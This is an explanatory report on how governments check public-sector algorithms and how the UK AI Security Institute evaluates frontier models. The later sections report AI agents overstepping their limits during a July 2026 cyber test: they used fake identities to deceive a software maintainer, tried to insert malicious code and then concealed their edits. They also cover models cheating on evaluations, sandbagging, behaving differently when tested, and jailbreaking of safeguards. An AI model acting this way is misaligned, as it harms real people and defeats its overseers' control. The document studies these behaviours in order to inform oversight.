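### Why the owner checks itself

The Act divides duties between the provider, who develops a system, and the deployer, who uses it. A department that builds and uses its own model has both sets of duties.

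As provider, the department must test the housing model before using it, against measures and thresholds it has set in advance. It must also look for bias in the data and keep technical documentation. A department that took these sensible requirements seriously would do much of what an outside tester does.

The provider must then show that the system meets the Act's requirements, a step called conformity assessment. For every listed use except biometrics, the provider does this alone. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the procedure, in which the provider checks its own quality management system, technical documentation and development process. The European Commission's *Article 43*, a page in its online guide to the Act, confirms that the procedure does not involve a notified body, which is an outside organisation that a member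 state has approved to assess products. The provider signs a declaration of conformity, which it keeps for ten years.

According to the preamble to the 2024 Act, the EU initially gave professional certifiers a narrow role because their experience was in product safety and AI posed different risks. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to the other listed uses without a new Act, but it must first consider how well the internal checks have worked and whether there are enough notified bodies.

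Face matching is the exception, because a provider whose system recognises people at a distance may use the internal check only if it has fully applied the EU's technical standards or the Commission's substitute for them. Otherwise, a notified body must assess the provider's quality management and documentation. For systems meant for the police or immigration authorities, the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, acts as the notified body.

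The standards are late, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, gives this as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. If the standards are still missing when the rules take effect, a new police face-matching system will need an outside assessment. Once they are available, its supplier can apply them instead. The EU therefore treats outside assessment partly as a substitute for missing standards, which is odd for a safeguard meant to protect the people being matched.

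A notified body's certificate for a listed use lasts at most four years. A substantial change to any high-risk system requires a new assessment, either internal or external. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider planned and documented at the start do not count as substantial.

### The fundamental rights assessment

As deployer, a public body must also assess how a high-risk system may affect fundamental rights before using it for the first time. It has to describe:

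- how it will use the system, for how long and how often
- which groups the system is likely to affect, and how it might harm them
- what human oversight there will be
- what the body will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain.

The Commission is to supply a questionnaire for this, and the deployer sends the completed form to the market surveillance authority, which does not have to approve it.

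No item on the list requires a measurement. For the housing model, the department could truthfully write that older tenants might face unnecessary reviews and that a trained officer looks at every case, without knowing how often the model flags older tenants whose claims are correct. The department may also reuse parts of its data protection assessment.

Gill-Pedro, a legal scholar at Lund University, argues that EU law gives affected suppliers no grounds to challenge a public authority that assesses an AI system more broadly or deeply than the Act requires, or that decides not to use AI at all. On that view, a department could require an independent test before using any scoring tool.

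The 2026 amendment also removes an obstacle to testing. Until then, the Act let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias, under strict safeguards. The amendment extends this permission to deployers of those systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems. It gives risk-scoring tools for public permits and licences as an example of systems whose bias can exclude people from public services. However, it doesn't require departments to use such data to check for bias.

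### What the authorities can demand

An outsider is most likely to see the housing model if an authority opens an investigation. The Act lets market surveillance authorities demand a provider's documentation, its training and test data and, if everything else has failed to settle the matter, its source code. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality commissions, can obtain the documents. If those are not enough, they can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test.

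These powers are considerable, and a test under them could meet most of the conditions for independence. But no authority has to use them on any particular system or by any particular date. Somebody must first suspect a problem, and the people a scoring model flags are badly placed to suspect one.

The authority may also be closely tied to the department it oversees. According to AI Equilibrium's newsletter *AI in Public Sector*, Poland chose to put its authority inside the Ministry of Digital Affairs, with a budget of 27 million zlotys a year and about 70 expert posts planned by 2027. Those experts will cover AI in every industry as well as in government.

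Companies that break the rules on high-risk systems face large fines, but each member state decides to what extent its public bodies can be fined. A more direct sanction bars public authorities from using a high-risk system that is missing from the EU's database, which is mostly open to the public.

### The new dates

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amendment postponed them a week before that date. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, which include benefits and biometrics, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. As of December 2026, the department that owns the housing model therefore does not yet have the high-risk duties described above.

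Systems already in use have longer to comply. The original Act gave public-sector systems until 2 August 2030, as AI Equilibrium reported before the amendment. On those terms, a department that launched the housing model in November 2027 could run it for more than two and a half years before it had to comply, as long as it did not significantly change the design. This gives departments a reason to launch early and then avoid significant design changes, even if the model needs them.

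Data protection law applies in the meantime. The Dutch regulator used it to fine the tax authority over the childcare benefits model.

### Canada's peer review

Canada's rules are older and in one respect stricter. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* dates from 2019 and covers any system, tool or statistical model that federal departments use to make a decision, or a related assessment, about a client. It explicitly covers systems based on fixed rules, so it would have applied to a system like Robodebt.

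A department first answers a questionnaire about the system's design, data and effects. The weighted answers put the system at one of four impact levels, from level 1 for small, brief and reversible effects to level 4 for very large and irreversible ones. The department must publish the results before launch.

Losing housing support can lead to eviction, which is hard to undo, so the housing model would probably reach level 3. At that level a human must make the final decision, and the most senior official in the department must approve the system. Anyone refused a benefit is entitled to a meaningful explanation. The department must also test the data and the model for bias, and have an expert review the system.

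Peer review is compulsory from level 2 upwards. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, levels 2 and 3 require at least one expert, and level 4 requires at least two, who must write separate reports. The expert may be an academic, a campaigner, a contractor or an official from elsewhere in government, normally with at least five years' experience. The guide recommends someone from outside the department and warns against two departments reviewing each other's work.

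The reviewer first checks whether the department has put the system at the right level. This check is useful because a department has an incentive to describe its system as harmless. But systems at level 1 have no reviewer, so no reviewer will correct a department that understates the impact enough to put its system there.

The rest of the review covers data quality, fairness, privacy, security and the model itself. It may take one to three months. Reviewers should have access to the model "where possible", but they assess the documents "without necessarily replicating the outputs". A reviewer could therefore approve the housing model without running it on any claims. In the UK regulators' terms, this is closer to a governance audit than to a technical one.

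The department also chooses the reviewer, writes the statement of work and pays any fee. It must publish the report before launch, though it can publish a plain-language summary instead if it gives a reason such as security or intellectual property. Because the department controls the scope, the review is not an independent test in the strict sense. It still has advantages over the EU's internal check, because someone with a professional reputation has to sign a report and the public can read at least a summary before the system affects anyone.

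The directive also requires departments that use proprietary software to make sure the government keeps the right to test it and to let external parties audit it. Without a clause like that, a supplier could refuse. The Dutch passport photograph office was in roughly that position.

The directive is an internal policy, so the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, decides what happens to a department that ignores it. An outsider can look for a system's peer review on the government's open data portal. If there isn't one, the outsider can't tell whether the system is at level 1 or outside the directive's scope, or whether the department has broken the rules.

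### American federal agencies

In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which set the rules for American federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The memorandum told agencies to test such systems before using them and to write an impact assessment, which had to include a review by someone in the agency who had not worked on the system. Agencies had a year to put these practices in place and then had to stop using any high-impact system that did not comply.

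An agency's chief AI officer could waive a requirement by finding in writing that it would increase overall risk or unacceptably hinder critical operations. The agency had to report waivers to the budget office. If an American federal agency owned the housing model, the reviewer and the person able to waive the review would both work for that agency.

### The UK's standard and framework

In the UK, the main rule specific to algorithms requires disclosure. The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template in which a public body explains how and why it uses an algorithmic tool. Since February 2024, government policy has required central departments to use it. The policy also covers arm's-length bodies, which operate at some distance from ministers, if they deal directly with the public. It does not bind councils or police forces, and it has no statutory basis.

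Departments were slow to start publishing records but then caught up. There were just over 70 records by May 2025, and the Government Digital Service reports that by the end of that year departments had published records for all the in-scope tools they had identified as of March 2025. This is good progress, but it doesn't cover arm's-length bodies, tools that departments had not identified, or tools adopted after March. A record can also give little detail, as with DWP's heavily redacted entry for the Advances model.

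The Cross-Government Testing Community, a network of officials, also published a draft framework for testing in June 2025, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*. It covers fixed rules as well as machine learning, chatbots and AI agents. It gives teams mostly good advice, which includes setting target error rates at the start of a project, comparing false negatives between groups, and testing again whenever the model or the data changes.

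But the framework is only advice, and a department that doesn't use it breaks no rule. The framework describes itself as "not a checklist or a rigid standard", and CDDO's *How do we test and assure AI in Government?* (2025), a post on an official blog, presents it as a baseline that any department can adapt to its needs. External audit is mentioned as something that testing of high-risk AI might "possibly" include.

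In the UK, the binding duties come from general law, and most require organisations to assess themselves. Data protection law requires an impact assessment for high-risk uses of personal data. Equality law requires public bodies to consider how their policies affect different groups, a duty that South Wales Police breached in its trial of live face matching. A department could use its own analysts to meet both requirements.

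The table shows what the housing model's owner would have to do in each place.

| | EU, once the rules apply | Canada, at level 3 | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose | Register the system and inform claimants | Publish the impact assessment and the expert's review or a summary | Publish a transparency record |
| Self-assess | Test before use, check conformity, assess effects on rights | Complete the questionnaire, test for bias | Assess effects on data protection and equality |
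| Outside examination before launch | None | One expert, chosen by the department | None |
| Outside examination later | If an authority decides to investigate | If the government authorises an audit | If a regulator or the National Audit Office decides to investigate |
| If the department does not comply | Authority can order changes or withdrawal; fines depend on national law | Treasury Board decides | No legal penalty for a missing record; regulators and courts enforce the general law |

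Australia would have another model if it set up the audit body that the Robodebt commission proposed, with the power to monitor automated decisions even when no department asked.

### Do public bodies comply?

Nobody can yet measure compliance with the EU's rules for high-risk AI. The Dutch algorithm register gives some idea of what to expect, because public bodies are asked to record similar information there: a description of each algorithm, its risk category and any impact assessment.

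Registration is voluntary. In December 2025, Bits of Freedom's *Lots of room for improvement surrounding the algorithm use in city counsels* (2025) noted that parliament had discussed making it compulsory for high-impact algorithms but had not passed a law. Ministries had promised to register their high-risk AI by the end of that year, according to a letter to parliament (Tweede Kamer, 2025).

The Dutch Algorithm Register grew from 1,034 descriptions in July 2025 to 1,450 in June 2026. It is hard to tell how many algorithms are missing. Open State Foundation's *Algoritmetransparantie 5 sterrenmodel samenvatting* (2024) estimated that the register held only 2% of high-impact government algorithms after two years, but that figure depends on an estimate of the total, which nobody has been able to count. The Dutch data protection authority had firmer evidence, which Privacy-Web's *Algoritmeregistratie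 in Nederland moet beter* reproduces. When the register held about 1,000 algorithms, more than half of municipalities and more than three-quarters of independent administrative bodies had registered none.

Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit, analysed the entries in December 2025. AI Equilibrium reports that the analysis covered 1,245 algorithms from 289 organisations and found that 53% of the high-impact ones lacked an impact assessment. It also found that municipalities gave the same type of system different risk ratings. The rating decides which duties apply under the AI Act, so this inconsistency could matter more than the missing assessments.

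The data protection authority found a fundamental rights assessment for only 5% of registered algorithms. This looks far worse than Algorithm Audit's finding, but the two are compatible. The authority looked for one kind of assessment across the whole register, including many algorithms that hardly need one, while Algorithm Audit looked for an impact assessment among the high-impact entries.

Neither figure measures how many organisations skipped an assessment, because some may have assessed an algorithm without recording it. In April 2026 the Dutch Algorithm Register listed a tool that matches job applicants to vacancies. The entry classified the tool as a high-risk AI system and included a promise of "objective, explainable and legally compliant recommendations", but the impact assessment field was empty.

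In December 2025 the state secretary wrote to the senate about a commitment to carry out, repeat and publish human rights assessments of AI (Eerste Kamer, *Grip op algoritmische besluitvorming bij de overheid*, 2025). Publication would let outsiders see which assessments exist and judge their quality. For now they have to request them. When Bits of Freedom asked two municipalities for theirs, neither could produce the documents within the legal time limit. One of the two was Utrecht, which has designed its own assessment to cover ethics as well as law.

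## How does the UK's AI Security Institute test AI models?

UK law doesn't require departments to submit their algorithms to an outside tester, but the government does test AI through the AI Security Institute (AISI), which describes itself as the world's largest government team working on AI safety and security. AISI mainly tests frontier models from private companies and concentrates on risks that could cause serious harm.

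The government launched AISI in November 2023, at an international summit on AI safety. Three months later, the institute had about two dozen researchers. It dropped the name AI Safety Institute in 2025, and by the end of that year it had studied more than 30 frontier systems.

In an early statement of its methods, the AI Safety Institute (2024) said it checks whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology, help them break into computers, act on its own in ways that people cannot control, or change what people believe. The institute also tests the safeguards that companies add to prevent misuse. It is not a regulator and does not declare any model safe, and the companies decide what to release.

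One of its first studies was more relevant to disputes over public services, since its results would matter to a school careers service considering a language model. Staff invented profiles of teenagers and had a model suggest careers for them. For a teenager with affluent parents and an interest in French and history, the model suggested becoming a diplomat 93% of the time. When the parents were less affluent, it suggested diplomat 13% of the time and historian 74%.

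### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose a company plans to release a new model in six weeks, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) wants to know whether the model could help an untrained person do dangerous laboratory work. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) explains how its staff would find out.

AISI can't test every model, so it first decides which ones are worth testing. It favours models that are likely to match or beat the best existing ones, and uses the computing power used in training as a rough guide. AISI admits that this could miss a dangerous model. For instance, a company might train a small model that is unusually good at biology.

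The company then has to agree to the test, because AISI has no legal power to demand a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri note in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). AISI asks for access that ordinary customers don't get, both to the version due for release and to one that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests. It also asks to switch off the safeguards, train the model further on particular tasks and talk to the staff who know it best. It seeks a guarantee that the company will not log the tests, since the company could otherwise train its next model on the questions. AISI gives each company and each exercise a code name, and limits the files to staff who need them.

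AISI chooses the tasks by working out how harm could come about and what a model would have to do at each step. For example, an untrained person would need a workable plan for an experiment and advice when it went wrong. Some abilities are too dangerous to test directly, so AISI uses a harmless task that requires similar skills and asks experts whether it is a fair substitute.

AISI does most of this work before the model arrives. It writes the tasks, the scoring rules and a draft of the report, and its research directors and outside advisers comment on them. This saves time and makes it harder for anyone to pick a convenient measure after seeing the results. Staff don't fix the exact prompts and tools in advance, because they have to adapt them to the new model.

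Testing has up to three stages. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. If they suggest a worrying increase in ability, staff spend another week or two testing the model by hand. If the increase is large, specialists test the model for several weeks, perhaps with a study of human volunteers. All three stages could easily use up the six weeks. In 2024 AISI called this arrangement an ideal that it was still working towards. The first stage is the weak point, because if the automated tests miss an ability, staff might never start the slower tests.

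Staff run the tests in Inspect, a program that AISI wrote and released to the public in May 2024, according to the AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*. Inspect gives the model a task, connects it to tools such as a command line through software called a scaffold, and scores the result. Anyone can read Inspect's code and build tests with it, but AISI keeps the details of its high-risk tasks secret, so outsiders cannot repeat those tests.

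Before the final runs, staff vary the instructions and the scaffold to get the model's best performance. They do this on separate tasks, because tuning on the test tasks would inflate the score. In one experiment, two weeks of work on the scaffold raised a leading model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points, according to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025).

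Scoring is simple when the model has to find a hidden piece of text, because it either succeeds or fails. For open-ended answers, experts write a marking guide, a second language model applies it, and staff compare its marks with those of human experts. The second model may still misread an answer or favour a certain style, so AISI has also developed a statistical method for checking these automatic markers.

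AISI compares models' scores with those of human experts. It has two sets of more than 280 open-ended questions, one in biology and one in chemistry. People with doctorates or similar experience scored 38% in biology. By 2025 the best models did about 60% better, which works out at a score of about 61% (0.38 × 1.6). The human score depends on the test conditions, since an expert with ten minutes and no internet will do worse than the same expert with several hours and a search engine.

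The same model may solve a task once and fail it the next time, so AISI usually runs each task ten times and publishes a margin of error. In 2026 it released a tool that keeps running tests where the results are uncertain and stops where they are already precise.

AISI aims to share its findings with the company before the model's release so that the company can strengthen its safeguards. The findings also inform government policy and go to national security partners, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). One of these partners is the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises the UK on cyber attacks. AISI publishes only some of its findings. The trends report mostly plots scores by date without naming the models, so readers can see how fast the field is advancing but not which company's model did badly.

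### What the different tests measure

Question sets are the quickest test. In an early exercise, language models' accuracy on 101 microbiology questions rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. But a model that answers questions correctly may still be unable to plan an experiment, so AISI also asks models to write complete laboratory procedures. Automatic markers score each procedure from one to ten, and a score below five means that it lacks something essential. Models first wrote workable procedures in late 2024. AISI had laboratory staff try some of the procedures to check that those with good scores worked.

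Other tests use agents, models that carry out many steps with tools. In a "capture the flag" challenge, the agent must get past a computer system's defences to find a hidden piece of text. AISI also gives agents software tasks and simplified versions of what a model would need to do to copy itself to other computers.

| Task | Success in 2023 | Success in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks for someone with under a year's experience | Under 9% | 50% |
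| Software tasks that take a person over an hour | Under 5% | Over 40% |
| Simplified steps towards self-copying | Under 5% | Over 60% |

These averages combine uneven results. In the self-copying tests, the best model at obtaining computing power succeeded 84% of the time, but the best at installing a copy there succeeded only 46% of the time. A real attempt would have to succeed at every stage in turn, without anyone noticing.

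A cyber range, which is a simulated network of computers, comes closer to a real attack because the agent has to find its own way through and each step depends on the last. In 2025 models were getting better at the easiest of the first three stages of one range, but still rarely completed the other two.

AISI also studies whether a model helps people. It asked volunteers without a scientific background to write a procedure for a virology experiment. One group could use frontier models, and the other had only the internet. The odds of writing a workable procedure were 4.7 times as high in the group with models, with a margin of error from 2.8 to 7.9. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. For example, if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, about 54% of the model group would have.

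The volunteers in that study only had to write the procedure. In other studies, AISI found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a language model's help, and that those who consulted it more were more likely to succeed. This correlation is weaker evidence than the comparison between groups, because persistent people may ask more questions and do better anyway.

To test safeguards, AISI's specialists pose as attackers and try to make a model answer requests it should refuse. They record how long they need to find a method that works across many such requests, and they have found one for every system they have tested. For two models released six months apart, the time needed to find one for biological requests rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

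The improvement depends on where companies have put their effort. The specialists needed five hours to get past one model's safeguards on biology but only 10 minutes to get past those on another kind of harmful request. More capable models were not much better protected. In a public competition, differences in general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack (R² = 0.097).

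### Cyber tests in 2026

AISI estimated in 2025 that the length of cyber task a model could complete was doubling about every eight months. In a May 2026 post, summarised on its *Updates on AISI's work* page, it said the doubling had sped up and recent models had exceeded the earlier trend.

One of those models was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, from the American think tank CEPA, reports that AISI was the only body outside the United States with access to judge the model's safety, and that it published an evaluation within a week. In that April 2026 evaluation, Mythos became the first model to complete a cyber range called The Last Ones. The range has about 20 computers in four sections, and an attacker has to complete 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

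By the end of April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had become the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks. On the hardest set of separate cyber tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% and Mythos 68.6%, Digital Today reported. Only eight of the 70 tasks that AISI uses to compare models over time are at this level, so the gap probably means little. GPT-5.5 took under 11 minutes to solve one task that might take a human expert about 12 hours.

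Mythos completed The Last Ones, a range that AISI describes as a small, weakly defended company network. This was a large advance on earlier models. CEPA summarised the evaluation as a warning that Mythos could hack into previously secure critical infrastructure, but the result doesn't show that, because a power station should be a good deal harder to break into than a weakly defended company network.

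#### Open and closed models

Mythos and GPT-5.5 are closed models, so people can use them only through a service that their makers control. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and keep using it even if the maker regrets releasing it. AISI therefore wanted to know how soon an open-weight model will match the best current closed models, since that is roughly how long defenders have to prepare.

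The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, gives results for two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short cyber tasks and could use up to 2.5 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Each also had ten runs at The Last Ones, with up to 100 million tokens per run. The institute then looked for an older closed model with similar results and counted the months between the two releases.

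| Open-weight model | Short tasks | The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Matched Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Matched Claude Opus 4.5, released almost 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Matched Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

AISI concluded that the best open-weight model was 4 to 7 months behind closed models, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. This lag is the time since closed models were at the same level, so it doesn't measure how far ahead they are now or how long the next step will take. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026 and matched closed models from November 2025 and February 2026, but closed models had already improved greatly in April with Mythos and GPT-5.5. AISI says its results don't predict whether open-weight models will improve by as much.

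The short tasks provide better evidence than the networks, because AISI used fewer networks and couldn't always tell whether a model that got stuck had lacked the skill for one step or lost track of a long plan. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

Cost also matters to an attacker. A full run at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, but the extra attempts help little if the model always gets stuck at the same step.

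AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested a third Chinese model, Kimi K3. They found that it trailed the leading American closed models on cyber tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) dates from the short period after the model's launch when it could not yet be downloaded. That timing is useful because nobody can take back an open-weight model after publication.

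#### Zero Energy

After models completed The Last Ones, AISI built a series of harder ranges, with advice from the NCSC. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in, so an agent has to find weaknesses they may not know about.

On 1 December 2026, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported the first results, all for OpenAI models. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 and that a technical fault unrelated to the test stopped the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, which AISI included for comparison, failed every time.

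The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Thesis9 advises caution because AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start.

So the result does not mean that a customer with the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra could break into a well-run company. But it is hard to dismiss, because the network was too difficult for GPT-5.6 Sol, a strong model of the previous generation. The NCSC responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). Zero Energy will also be less useful for measuring the next models, since a test that a model always passes can't show further improvement.

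### The persuasion experiments

AISI tests persuasion through ordinary conversation. In three studies, people discussed political issues with a language model, and researchers measured how much their views changed compared with a control group. *Science* published the work on 4 December 2025.

Larger models persuaded people more. To isolate the effect of size, the researchers gave open-source models of various sizes the same conversational training. They then trained some models specifically to persuade, which made more difference than size did. In two open-source models, one such method added 2 to 3 percentage points to the effect on people's views. A small model with this training could persuade about as well as a much larger one, so a campaign group wouldn't need a frontier company's help to build a persuasive model.

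The researchers also checked whether the models' claims were true. Telling a model to use plenty of facts and evidence made it more persuasive but less accurate, and training for persuasion also reduced accuracy. The evidence on model size is less clear. AISI's summary says that larger models tended to be less accurate, but accuracy rose with size among the open-source models with identical training. Accuracy varied widely among the companies' own models.

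These experiments show how persuasive a model can be with someone who has agreed to discuss politics with it, but in real life people can end the conversation. A second project studied actual use through a survey of nearly 2,500 UK voters and two randomised trials. It found no sign so far that these persuasive abilities had led people to believe more misinformation.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, some of the models AISI was testing acted against real people. AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one, using seven models in 122 runs. It had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and had switched off the companies' cyber safeguards.

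On the morning of 28 July, security staff at the AI Security Institute (AISI) received an alert that data was leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Within an hour they had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents had taken 19 actions outside the limits of the test, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

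In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source software project. It researched the volunteers who maintained the project, created several fake identities and used them to press one of the volunteers to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The volunteer refused to approve the code. The agent also sent harmful files to real people. One agent left messages that later agents found and used. AISI found no evidence of lasting harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

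Overall, 10 of AISI's 122 runs (8%) included an unauthorised action, but the rate was higher for Mythos 5, at nine of 43 runs, or about one in five. This rate doesn't predict how Mythos 5 would behave elsewhere, because the conditions were unusual and some agents used what earlier ones had left behind, so the runs weren't independent.

AISI says the agents acted this way because they were trying to complete a hard task and nobody had told them which methods were off limits. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules. But agents broke the limits even in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI can't tell how far the agents believed that the people they were dealing with were real.

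Experts outside AISI disagreed about how to interpret the behaviour. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that people had asked the systems to hack and the systems did so. She worries that talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind the incident. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, was more concerned that models from several companies had now chosen routes that nobody had authorised. He argued that the companies still can't prevent this, even though they have every commercial reason to do so.

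Both may be right, since AISI's choices made the actions possible and the models' training did not prevent them. Later tests give Hobbhahn's view some support. In September AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

The case against AISI's own conduct is clearer. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the NCSC, compared the incident with other recent ones. OpenAI's agents had found a way out of containment, Anthropic and Meta had connected tests to the internet by accident, and AISI had allowed internet access on purpose. He said nobody was monitoring the agents in any of these cases. "You just don't test without monitoring," he told the magazine. AISI had general security monitoring, but nothing designed to follow a test as it ran, and the behaviour had started three days before the alert. AISI admitted that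 it had accepted the risk of open internet access with weaker models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

AISI's report also presents the incident as an example of the institute doing its job by exposing dangerous behaviour in a "controlled evaluation". That description is generous, because the test was meant to compare two networks, and the volunteers whom the agent tried to deceive had not agreed to take part. However, AISI had published a detailed account of its own mistakes by 6 August, when Dunton reported on them in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (2026). It also said it planned an independent review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

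AISI stopped its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made three changes and could resume most of its testing. It had tightened control over internet access, started monitoring tests as they run, and reassessed how it designs the tests and the environments they run in. AISI described these changes as one phase of a longer programme. Limiting internet access makes the tests safer but can also make them less realistic, because a real attacker would have no such limit.

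### What can these tests establish?

If a model completes a task and staff have checked how it did so, it is capable of the task under those conditions. The check is important because a model can score highly by taking a shortcut, without showing the skill the task was meant to measure. In July 2026, AISI reported finding models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

A low score is harder to interpret. One reason is chance. If a model succeeds at a task with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance that it fails n times in a row is

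(1 − p)ⁿ.

If a model completes an attack 3% of the time, the chance that it fails all ten runs of a test is 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%, so AISI would probably record a score of zero. An attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts may not be independent, and a defender might notice the first few, but a zero from ten runs doesn't mean that the model can't do it. Perfect scores have the same limitation. A model with a true success rate of 78% would have about a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times out of 12, as GPT-6.2 Astra did on Zero Energy.

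A low score may also mean that the testers did not draw out everything the model can do. AISI reached a 25% success rate on one set of cyber tasks with a better scaffold that used about an eighth of the tokens a weaker one needed. In 2026 it found that raising the limit on computing power changed which tasks models could solve and how fast the field appeared to be advancing. A criminal group or a hostile state might spend more time and money on a single goal than AISI can in the weeks before a release.

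A model might also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Models can do this when told to. AISI searched more than 2,700 records of its past tests for signs that a model had sandbagged unprompted, and found none. But it looked for models that wrote in their reasoning that they intended to do badly, so it could have missed a model that sandbagged without writing this. In a few cases, models recognised that they were in a test and behaved differently.

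Finally, people may be able to do more with a model after the test, even if the model stays the same. AISI compared leading models with a basic scaffold against the best scaffolds built by outside developers, using a standard set of software tasks. In late 2024, the better scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%. A low pre-release score can therefore be out of date a few months later.

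## How independent is the UK institute?

AISI is fairly independent of the companies whose models it tests, except that it needs a company's permission to test a model before release. It is much less independent of the government, because it is part of it. That has mattered little so far, since ministers have less reason to hide a fault in an American company's model than a fault in one of their own departments.

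### Independence from the companies

AISI decides what to test and how, so a company has little chance to steer it towards an easy test. Taxpayers, not companies, pay for the tests, and AISI's funding doesn't depend on what it finds.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) still has close relations with the industry. It advertises on its home page an expanded research agreement with Google DeepMind, which develops frontier models. Joint research probably improves AISI's tests, because its staff learn how the newest models work, but an audit office would be wary of a similar partnership with a body it audits.

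Personal ties can also raise doubts about independence. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI work with ARIA, the state agency for ambitious research, on ways to verify what AI systems do. ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, has taken a lobbying role at Anthropic while keeping his post. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called this a "clear conflict of interest" in a letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026).

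#### Seventeen days without early access

Access is the weak point in AISI's independence, because the institute relied on Anthropic's goodwill for early access to two of the company's models, Mythos and Fable. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations to have had both models before their release. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a record of the debate, also quotes the minister as saying that this early access served to identify risks in advance.

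In September the White House asked the leading American companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, according to press reports cited by Cavanaugh and Camilleri. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model, and the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, raised this in the Commons, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. AISI regained its access after 17 days.

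Suppose again that a company plans to release a model in six weeks. A 17-day delay would leave 25 days, and AISI's automated tests and first round of manual tests can take up to 28. Unless the company postponed the release, AISI might have no time for the slow specialist tests, which it uses when a model looks most worrying.

The episode also showed that a developer can favour outside testing and still do what the White House asks. That same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling on governments to slow the pace of AI development.

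#### Candour about test results

AISI's dependence on access could also lead it to soften its reports, since criticising one model might make it harder to get the next. Outsiders would not notice if it left something out. Before the 2024 election, a Commons committee asked AISI to name the models it had tested before release, summarise the results and state whether it had requested changes, according to *Will the UK’s unique AI regulatory model survive its election*, a commentary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. AISI now names models in several of its reports, but if it publishes nothing about a model, it may have found nothing, withheld the results or never had the model.

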